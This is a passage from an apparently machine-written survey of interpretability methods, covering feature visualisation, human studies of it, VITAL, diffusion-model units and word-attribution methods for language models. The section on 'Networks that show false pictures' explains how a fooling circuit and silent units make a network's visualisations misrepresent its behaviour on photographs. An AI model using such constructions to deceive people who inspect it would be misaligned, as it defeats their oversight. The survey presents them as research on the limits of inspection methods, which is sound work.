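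Every remedy therefore makes the method less independent of real photographs. *Feature Visualization* places the remedies on a scale from no restriction, which yields noise, to the real images that most excite the unit, which bring back misleading correlations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar concern that hand-made penalties introduce bias. It adds that priors lose information when they pass through a text prompt, and proposes a diffusion-based method, EnergyDPS, to avoid both problems.

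### Causes and accompaniments

Top examples can't separate things that always occur together. If every photograph that excites a unit shows a dog's eyes within a dog's face, the photographs don't reveal which of the two matters. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation can reveal this, because the search needn't draw a face if the eyes alone excite the unit. Optimisation can also help when no collection has suitable photographs, for example to find what would excite two units at once. Adding a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic.

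A single generated image can still mislead. For one InceptionV1 channel, the search produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so fur texture became the better explanation. Real photographs supported this explanation, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Rewarding variety can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

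Carloni's images for the class units "hammer", "nail" and "screw" contained fingers and hands, and the image for "llama" contained a diamond-patterned wire fence. If the fence raises the llama score, it is a cause of the unit's activation, even though it only accompanies llamas in the world. The image is then useful because it reveals a spurious association that the network learned from photographs taken at zoos.

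These images help only if a person can recognise what they show, as with the fence. Carloni also retrained a network to tell male from female patients in chest X-rays, with 95.8 percent accuracy. The images for its two output units were abstract and gave no clue to what the network relied on. Carloni tried several restrictions suited to X-rays, but they didn't help. Higher activation doesn't guarantee a clearer picture either. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model of brain responses, targeting a region known to respond to faces. The clearest face did not come from the run with the highest activation. The study recommends choosing pictures by eye from several runs, which is sensible for illustration but lets the viewer's expectations influence the result.

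### Can people predict a unit from its images?

If generated images explain a unit, a person who has seen them should be able to predict its activation on new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1 channels. Participants saw images that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs excited it strongly. The images they saw first were either generated with the *Feature Visualization* method or natural photographs from the extremes of the channel's activation range.

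In the first experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent with natural ones. With natural references, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people found the same advantage for natural images among both experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly exciting image instead of nine, accuracy was 65 percent with a synthetic image and 73 percent with a natural one. Participants did not do significantly better on channels that looked especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones.

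The 82 percent is good evidence that synthetic images carry information about a unit. It is also close to the best they can do, because the two photographs in each question came from opposite ends of the channel's range. The comparison somewhat favours natural references, because photographs resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the unit. But people want to understand how a network behaves on photographs, so the advantage matters in practice.

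This task doesn't test the claim about causes, because a person can match dogs with dogs without knowing whether the eyes or the whole face matter. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Fifty online workers took part in each of five conditions, and two of the researchers also did the task as experts.

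| Reference images | Online workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic and natural together | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Any kind of reference image helped a little, and synthetic images had no advantage over photographs. Two simple rules that use no reference images did nearly as well, at 63 percent. One is to choose the copy whose main object is less hidden, and the other is to choose the copy where the square covers the less varied area. If synthetic images isolated causes in a form that people can use, people should have done better on this task with them than with photographs.

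The result counts strongly against the claim but does not refute it. The square covers about a sixth of a usual-sized image, so it often hides both an eye and much of the face. Accuracy also varied widely between units and tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. The study shows that people gain no special causal insight from these pictures for typical InceptionV1 units at the scale of large patches, but a test with smaller patches might find some.

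### Networks that show false pictures

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) consider a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test images. They built two kinds of network where this is possible.

The first contains a *fooling circuit* of six units. Unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. Unit $E$ is a classifier that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The remaining three compute

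$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \quad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)), \quad A = B + C,$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. The table works through three cases with invented activations and $k = 100$.

| Input | $D$ | $F$ | $E$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic image during the search | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

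$A$ copies the feather unit exactly on photographs and the doughnut unit exactly during activation maximisation, so the search produces an image of a doughnut. This depends on $E$, a small convolutional network that Geirhos and colleagues trained to tell photographs from synthetic images. The training set had about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 synthetic images, including unfinished ones from every stage of the search. $E$ classified 99.49 percent of new images correctly.

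They attached a copy of the circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, so that the picture generated for each of the 1,000 classes was that of a different class. They could also make units produce the Mona Lisa. Falsifying every picture in the layer lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. On NINCO, a collection of images of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, 98.62 percent of the network's answers stayed the same.

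The second construction needs no classifier. It works because activation maximisation drives a unit far beyond any activation that photographs produce. Geirhos and colleagues added a *silent unit* to each of the 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, another convolutional network. The silent unit's filter mixes the original filter with a strong unrelated pattern, and its output is zero until its response exceeds a threshold that no photograph reaches. Activation maximisation crosses that threshold, after which the unrelated pattern dominates the generated image. The generated images were nearly the same for all 512 units, and the network's accuracy did not change.

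These constructions prove that a picture that drives a unit to the extreme of its range can be unrelated to how the unit behaves on photographs. An inspector given someone else's network therefore can't rely on such pictures alone. The constructions don't show that ordinary training ever produces circuits like these. Geirhos and colleagues accept that deliberate deception may rarely be plausible, and that anyone who knows of a particular trick can easily look for it. In the first construction, the pictures generated for the original feather and doughnut units are also still the true ones.

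### Comparing the routes through an unaltered network

For a network that nobody has tampered with, Geirhos and colleagues propose a check. A good synthetic image of a cat should excite roughly the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They took ten random classes from the last layer of an ordinary Inception-V1, generated ten images for each, and compared activations at each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers. Their measure was rank correlation, which is high when two images put the activations in a similar order. They rescaled it to

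$$s = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{synthetic}}$ is the average between synthetic images and photographs of their class. A score of 1 means that synthetic images of cats, for example, resemble photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that they resemble photographs of cats no more than photographs of other classes do.

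The score stayed close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have unusual colours and edges, but the gap extends into layers that respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues also found that unfamiliar images do not all score this low. Two NINCO photographs of the same class, which the network had no category for, were still far more alike than the synthetic images and their photographs were, except in the last few layers.

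This is stronger evidence against the method than the fooling circuits are, because the network is unaltered. It shows that synthetic images produce high activations through unusual processing, so they can't be used to learn how the network processes photographs. It doesn't show that the images depict the wrong thing. Part of the gap may reflect layout, because the comparison matches activations position by position and synthetic images often repeat a motif across the frame. The comparison also covers only the final units of one network. A method can also pass the check and still mislead, for example by producing a realistic picture of a cow standing on grass for a unit that responds to grass.

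### What the extremes of a function reveal

*Don't trust your eyes* ends with a mathematical argument that assumes the method works perfectly. Suppose a unit computes a function $f$ whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. A user receives the exact images that maximize and minimize $f$, along with their activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The user may then apply any rule to predict $f$ on other images. The simplest rule is to always guess the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, which is off by at most $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$.

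Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For any unit and any rule, there is another possible unit with the same two images and the same two activations on which the rule errs by at least that much for some input. For example, two units that take a single pixel as input can both have an activation of 0 when the pixel is 0 and 1 when the pixel is 1. The first stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, then climbs steadily to 1. The second starts climbing immediately, reaches 1 when the pixel is at 0.5, and stays there. A rule based only on the extremes must make the same prediction for both units, but at 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

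A second theorem covers a more modest goal, namely to tell whether the activation on a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. No rule can guarantee this either. The guarantee depends on what the user already knows about the unit:

| Known about the unit | What its extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is part of a neural network, even a trained one | Nothing better than the midpoint |
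| It is made of linear pieces, or never changes direction as inputs rise | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | Perhaps a smaller error, but no exact prediction |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | Closer to maximum or minimum, if the rate is low enough |
| It is linear with several inputs | No general guarantee |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Exact prediction everywhere |

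The theorems concern guarantees and measure error at the worst possible input. They don't show how often trained networks contain units like the troublesome ones, a question Geirhos and colleagues describe as unsolved. The theorems are therefore consistent with the 82 percent in the prediction study, where people's assumptions about what image networks tend to detect were often right and the questions used photographs from the extremes. The argument also applies to top examples, since two units can share the photographs that excite them most and differ on the rest. This is a reason to look at the middle of a unit's range, whichever kind of image one starts from.

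Geirhos and colleagues say feature visualisations are useful for analysing what a network represents. They recommend using them to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as real examples. The evidence from people fits this advice. Their results also suggest where the visualisations may be more trustworthy. Among 84 Inception-V1 units, people found a unit easier to interpret when the direction of its gradient changed less at the start of the search. The correlation was moderate ($-0.36$), and other measures of simplicity showed no such link.

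### Matching real images instead of maximising

If extreme activations cause the trouble, a method can avoid aiming for them. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real reference images. For a class unit, the references are photographs of that class, and for an inner unit, they are the image patches that excite it most. An image that repeats a dog's eye fifty times produces more high activations in the eye channel than the references do, so the method discourages such repetition.

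The comparison sorts each channel's activations in both images and matches them by rank. Suppose a channel has the activations 1, 5 and 2 at three positions of the generated image, and 4, 0 and 3 in the reference. The smallest generated value gets the smallest reference value as its target, and so on, which gives the targets 0, 4 and 3. The search then reduces the squared differences between the generated activations and these targets. The positions of the reference values don't affect the targets, so the eye may be anywhere in the picture.

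An image generated to match real images may copy features that only appear alongside what excites the unit. For example, the reference images for a unit that responds to birds' beaks may be full of grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the target unit, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method also used to produce region maps. In one of their examples, a channel was strongly active on the background of a photograph, but by the relevance scores, only the ears contributed to the target.

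*VITAL* compares its method with ascent on waves, as in the earlier recipe, and with MACO and DeepInversion. MACO refines ascent on waves by fixing the strength of each wave at its value in a typical image and adjusting only the waves' positions. DeepInversion is a method for generating images of a class. The table shows how often a network assigned the generated image to the intended class. The first column gives the results for ResNet50, the network under study. The other two give the results for CLIP, used as an independent check, on images generated from ResNet50 and from a vision transformer.

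| Images | ResNet50's own answer | CLIP, for ResNet50 | CLIP, for the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| Ascent on waves | 21.3% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | – |
| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% | 68.2% |

In a study, 58 people rated how well an image fitted a class name, rated how well the image generated for an inner unit matched the real patches that excite the unit, and described an image in their own words. *VITAL* received far more high ratings than the other methods in both rating tasks. A program scored how close each description came to the true class name, and the median score for *VITAL* was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods. Its weakest images scored about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the weakest images from the others.

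*VITAL* clearly produces pictures that people can recognise, including for transformers, where the older methods nearly always fail. It is harder to judge whether the pictures explain the units better, because the method makes an inner unit's image resemble the patches that excite it, and the second part of the study favours images with this resemblance. People were not asked in any of the three parts to predict an activation on a new photograph or the effect of covering part of one. A supplementary multiple-choice study also favoured *VITAL*, but the main evidence is about recognition. Using real references also moves the method closer to top examples on the scale described earlier, so its claim to isolate causes now depends on the relevance scores.

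### Units inside image generators

Activation maximisation has so far explained networks that classify images. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) extends it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a *diffusion model*. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

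The procedure needs several changes for a model that removes noise in stages. A unit can have different roles at different stages, so the researchers first find up to three stages at which the unit is most often among the most active. They then adjust the compressed image rather than the pixels, which is about ten times faster. Each stage is meant to work on an image with a certain amount of noise, so they can mix the right proportion of fresh noise into the compressed image before every step, although this improved the results for some units and worsened them for others. They also penalise values outside the range that the decoder can handle.

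When the search began from random noise, it ended in noise for every unit they tested. They therefore began it from an image that the model generated while they artificially strengthened the unit.

They compared raw channels and SAE latents from the same layer. The pictures for channel 25 mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and its top examples were dogs, cats and bears. The pictures for SAE latents were much more coherent. One latent produced human figures at two of its three stages, and its top examples also contained people. Another produced coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right at every stage. Its top examples had no object or texture in common, but all were composed along that diagonal, which was noticeable only because of the generated pictures.

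The diagonal latent shows what a generated image can add. A person who looked only at the top examples would probably have searched for a shared object and found none. The generated image suggests a hypothesis that those examples then support. The strokes are also unlikely to be left over from the starting image, since images made by strengthening the latent showed no consistent diagonal.

The evidence is otherwise thin. The researchers judged the pictures themselves, tuned their settings on the first 30 channels and the first 30 latents of a single layer, and kept the better of two noise settings for each unit. The pictures also produce activations well above the normal range. The diagonal latent reached 10.6, compared with a peak of 3 to 4 in ordinary use. The silent units in ResNet-50 relied on this kind of gap, so the case for these pictures depends largely on their agreement with real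 examples.

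## Marking the words that drive a unit or an answer

In text, the counterpart of a region map is a sentence in which each word's colour shows how much that word contributed to a unit's activation or to the model's answer. The arithmetic is the same for both, so $f(x)$ below stands for either value on the text $x$.

### Four ways to score a word

The most direct way to score word $i$ is to delete it and measure the change, $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. This is occlusion with words instead of patches, and it takes $n$ extra runs of the model for a text of $n$ words.

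*Gradient times embedding*, the text version of gradient times input, estimates all these changes from one forward pass and one backward pass. A word's score is the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of $f$ with respect to that embedding. This is how far $f$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and $f$ kept changing at its present rate. The estimate can be wrong because that rate may change as the embedding shrinks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input scores zero, although increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

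Their remedy is *integrated gradients*, the path method already familiar from images. A baseline $x'$, which represents the absence of input, takes the place of the blank image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct credit of 1. For text, $i$ indexes the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a word's score is the sum of its numbers' scores. All the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the path are usually enough to estimate the average gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The method sensibly gave high scores to "how many" when the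 network predicted a number, but it also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

*Shapley values* come from the economics of sharing costs. To compute them, we remove all the words, put them back one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes in the output. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. These values also add up to the total change in the output. Ten words can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so programs estimate the values from a sample of orders.

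Two methods can disagree even when each one's scores add up correctly. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ and the inputs go from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input along the whole path, while Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

When $f$ is the score of a next word, it also helps to specify an alternative word to compare it with. After "A report about the Impressionists", a model may continue with "has". Ferrando and colleagues explain that attributing the score for "has" alone mixes several reasons, such as why a verb fits here and why it is singular. Attributing the *difference* between the scores for "has" and "have" removes most of the reasons the two words share.

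### Why "not bad" has no fair division

Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "not bad" | +2 |

Removing "not" lowers the score from 2 to −3, so deletion gives "not" a credit of 5. Removing "bad" lowers it from 2 to −1, so "bad" gets a credit of 3. The credits add up to 8, although the phrase scores only 2.

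Shapley values average each word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "not" comes first, it changes the score by −1, and "bad" then adds 3. If "bad" comes first, it changes the score by −3, and "not" then adds 5. The averages are 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad", which sum to 2, the total change from adding both words.

A reader can't tell from either pair of numbers that the words act jointly. A model that ignores "bad" and always adds 2 for "not" would have the same Shapley values. The deletion scores would be the same for a model that starts at −6 and always adds 5 for "not" and 3 for "bad", since deleting one word at a time never tests the empty text. The missing number belongs to the pair:

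$$2 - (-1) - (-3) + 0 = 6.$$

If "not" contributes −1 to the score of "not bad", "bad" contributes −3, and having both words contributes another 6, the phrase scores 2. A heat map gives each word one colour, so it cannot show that the 6 belongs to the pair.

For longer texts, the number of possible groups of words explodes. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on the observation that only a few groups usually matter. They write the model's output, with only the words in the set $T$ left unmasked, as

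$$f(T) = \sum_S (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(S),$$

where each group of words $S$ has one coefficient $F(S)$, and then look for the few large coefficients. In the "not bad" example, the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty group, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair, so the pair has the largest. The method borrows from error-correcting codes to choose which words to mask, and it can handle about a thousand words or sentences. For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds the double negative "never fails", where single-word methods mark "never" and "fails" as two separately positive words.

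Kang and colleagues compared methods by using each one's scores to predict the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked versions of a text. Scores that included groups of words improved the predictions by up to about 20 percent over single-word scores, but computing them takes tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs only a tenth as many runs because it uses the fact that when a large group matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too.

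Parts of an image also interact, as the lamp's shade and stem did under occlusion. Kang and colleagues gave a vision-language model a photograph that it described as a dog playing with a basketball. The dog patches and the ball patches contributed more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Different parts of the dog contributed less together than the sum of theirs, because they were partly redundant. A person who sees the dog and the ball highlighted can guess that the combination matters, but a highlighted "bad" in a positive review looks like a mistake.

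### Text has no grey patch

All four scores compare the text with a version that has something missing, but there is no obvious way to represent a missing word. A black image is a valid input to an image network, but Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a text made of all-zero embeddings is not a valid input to a text network. They use it because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. Deleting a word leaves only real words, but the resulting sentence is often ungrammatical.

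Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways to remove a word:

- cut it out and close the gap
- replace it with a special mask token
- set its embedding to zero
- leave it in place but block attention to it
- have another model fill the gap with likely words, and average over the results.

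Researchers trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two early transformers, on two classification tasks. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the words with mask tokens or blocked attention to them. On film reviews, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did. Filling the gaps with likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because those words add their own meaning.

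Their main objection to odd inputs is that the model's response to them depends largely on the random numbers from which training started. If a model is trained to judge single words, and an explanation replaces the word with a mask token, every score depends on the model's output for that token, which never occurred in training. The explanation therefore depends partly on those random numbers too.

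A model can give the same answer with higher confidence after its input loses the words a person would expect to matter. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed this before transformers became standard. Its method, *input reduction*, repeatedly removes the least important word from an input for as long as the model keeps its answer. Given a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", a reading-comprehension model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction had cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

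Such remnants were typical, with an average of 2.3 words left from each question. People's score on a sample of the questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when they saw only the remnants, and they showed little preference for the remnants over words left by random deletion. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the method removed "Broncos" first. The passage named the practice grounds of both teams, so the question was unanswerable without that word, yet the model's confidence stayed high. Heat maps were also unstable during the reductions. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the method removed a single minor word.

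Feng and colleagues blame the models rather than the scoring methods, because the models had not been trained to give uncertain predictions on nonsense. When they trained the models further to do so on such remnants, accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same and the average remnant grew to 5.0 words. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". Further training on randomly shortened questions gave no such improvement.

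Input reduction also undermines two common tests of word scores. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's confidence after removing the highest-scoring words, and should be large. *Sufficiency* is the drop after keeping only those words, and should be small. Keeping only "did" raises the model's confidence in the Tesla answer by 0.13, so the sufficiency test rates that word as better than a perfect explanation.

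As a remedy, Hase and colleagues also proposed training the model on a second copy of every example with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points and almost eliminated the difference between ways of removing a word. However, explanations often scored worse on the retrained models, by up to 24 points in comprehensiveness for one search method. Explanations for ordinary models had seemed good in large part because odd inputs easily push those models' confidence to 0 or 1.

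*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also proposes fixing the problem during training. It sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the model must have seen that kind of changed input in training. Gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people remove whole words. Deletion methods fail the second unless training included masked text.

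Other researchers changed the path that integrated gradients follows, not the model. On a straight line from the embedding of "good" to the baseline, almost none of the points are embeddings of real words, and the model has never had to process such points. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) uses a path that passes close to real words. The method picks a word near the current one and adjusts its embedding so that each number lies between the corresponding numbers for the original word and the baseline.

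For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the original word is at (4, 2), the baseline at (0, 0) and the neighbour at (3, 3). The method keeps the neighbour's first number because 3 lies between 0 and 4. The second number lies outside the range from 0 to 2, so the method replaces it with a value just inside, such as 1.8. The path then goes through (3, 1.8), which is near a word's embedding but does not match any word exactly.

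On film reviews, the average distance to the nearest real word fell from 0.34 to 0.23 for one model. The bent path beat the straight one and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The measures included comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so the doubts about those two also apply to this improvement.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that the bent path, though it stays near real words, can still pass through sentences that mean something different from the original. It proposes the mask token as the baseline for models that have one. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) offers another path close to real words. No real sentence lies a tenth of the way from "good" to the baseline, so none of these paths removes the underlying difficulty.

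### Short phrases as image patches

One kind of text network is close enough to an image network for highlighting to work almost as it does on photographs. In a convolutional text classifier, each filter slides along the sentence and covers a few words at a time. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied such networks on reviews, with filters two to four words wide. A filter $u$ has a separate list of weights $u_k$ for each word position within its window, and its score for a phrase of $\ell$ words is

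$$u_1 \cdot w_1 + u_2 \cdot w_2 + \dots + u_\ell \cdot w_\ell,$$

where $w_k$ is the embedding of the $k$-th word. Only the highest score in the text goes on to the next layer. A researcher therefore knows exactly which phrase set the filter's output, and can read off each word's share without deleting anything.

One filter in a network trained on reviews of electronics gave "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42, with the three words contributing 2.30, 4.32 and 2.80. It gave "is not good" a score of 1.70, because "not" contributed −3.40. The filter therefore detects praise and also rules out negated praise. Someone who saw only the phrases that activate it would miss the effect of negation, since "not" never appears in them.

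A filter can also respond to several classes of phrase. Jacovi and colleagues grouped all the phrases that a filter scored highly enough to matter by which word positions contributed most to the score. For one filter in a network trained on restaurant and other business reviews, 83 percent of the phrases were like "am so grateful", where most of the score comes from the last word. The other 17 percent were like "go wrong when", where most of it comes from the first two. The filter treats "go wrong" as positive because reviewers nearly always write that you "can't go wrong" with something. The highlighted words suggest the opposite of what the reviewer meant because "can't" is just outside the filter's window.

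Every text has a highest-scoring phrase for each filter, even when nothing in the text suits that filter, so many highlighted phrases are meaningless. Jacovi and colleagues found a threshold for each filter below which its score poorly predicted the network's answer. Setting scores below the thresholds to zero removed about 44 percent of the highest-scoring phrases, and accuracy rose slightly. Their explanations show only the remaining phrases.

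Real phrases rarely have a filter's highest-scoring word in every position. For one filter, the highest-scoring phrase in the reviews was "still working perfect", at 6.42. Choosing the best word for each position separately gives "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.00 but isn't something people would write. Averaged over filters, the best real phrase scored 30 percent less than the best possible one.

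### Where a unit is active and what made it active

A text filter can respond only to the few words it covers, but attention can bring a unit in a transformer language model information from any earlier position. The unit may therefore be active on one word because of an earlier one, just as the "despair" latent in CLIP was active away from the pills that caused its activation.

To find what made a unit active, we need a score for each pair of positions:

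$$s_{i \leftarrow j} = a_i(x) - a_i(x_{-j}), \qquad j < i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation at position $i$, and $x_{-j}$ is the text without the earlier token $j$. A text of 100 tokens has 100 activations to highlight but 4,950 of these scores.

The GPT-2 neuron that is active just after a comma shows why the position $i$ matters. In "red, green and blue", the neuron is active on "green". Deleting the comma switches it off. Deleting "green" moves the activation to "and", which now follows the comma, so the neuron's highest activation in the text hardly changes. A program that tracks only this maximum would give "green" a score near zero. A program that always reads the third position would compare the neuron's activation on "green" with its activation on "and". Blocking attention to a token instead of deleting it avoids this confusion because the other tokens keep their places.

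Attention weights are an incomplete measure of which words matter, because they leave out the length of the vector that each weight multiplies. With invented numbers, a weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.2 adds at most 0.14 to the unit's input, while a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 2 can add 0.6. Ferrando and colleagues describe improved scores that multiply the weight by the length of the transformed vector. They also explain that a position in a later layer already contains a mixture of information from earlier layers. Researchers often trace this mixture back by combining the scores layer by layer, but critics consider the assumptions behind this too simple. A full account has to follow the influence through the units in between, which takes more work than marking words.

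### Tests on large language models

Most recent tests check whether word scores explain a model's answers, not the activation of its units. Ideally, changing words with high scores should change the answer, and changing the others should not.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that one such test is seriously flawed because it favors methods that give high scores to everything. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, sets the embeddings of the other words to zero, and measures how much the model's predictions change. Methods with higher scores therefore keep more words and do better. On film reviews with the model Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, against 17 to 21 for the usual gradient and attention methods. On the sufficiency version of the test, random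 scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep 1.5 words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which preserves the ranking but keeps only about 1.1 words.

With this correction, Huang and Chan compared eight methods on Llama and Mistral-7B, using five datasets. On comprehensiveness, their own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average for both models, but random scores did better on average than three of the eight methods for one model and two for the other. On sufficiency, no method dominated, and the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context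 or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, these results give little support for drawing strong conclusions from the few brightest words of a heat map. In their example of a negative review, which contains the phrase "very little positive", several methods marked "positive" and missed the words that reverse it.

Methods that remove many combinations of words do better than single deletions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a model with 0.8 billion parameters on 100 examples. LIME and two methods based on Shapley values consistently beat both single deletion and random scores. LIME fits a weighted sum of words to the model's outputs on many partly masked texts. On one task, removing the top words chosen by these three methods lowered the log-odds of the answer by 4.7 to 4.9, compared with 4.1 for the words chosen by single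 deletion. We would expect this from the "not bad" example, since single deletions never show what a word does when others are missing too.

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a word in the prompt can affect the answer through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore links the scores for successive pieces of generated text into a graph and traces the influence back to the prompt. On two question-answering datasets, the graph was more faithful than direct scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11 percent on average, and on mathematics problems the average gain was 16 percent.

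All these tests judge the scores by damaging the text, so the missing-word problem affects the test as well as the method. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, avoided part of this problem by building prompts whose decisive example they knew in advance. A prompt might contain "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh", which fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters", and a single example, "vvv → vvvvv", which fits only "add two letters". The model must then complete "i →", and a good method should give the decisive example the highest score. Ye and colleagues ran six such tasks on six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and counted only the questions that the model answered correctly.

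Among the gradient methods, using the size of the gradient alone usually worked best and integrated gradients worst. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because the intermediate points between an empty prompt and the full one no longer represent the same task. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example had been most informative worked better on larger models, at least in some tasks, but worse as the number of examples grew from 10 to 100.

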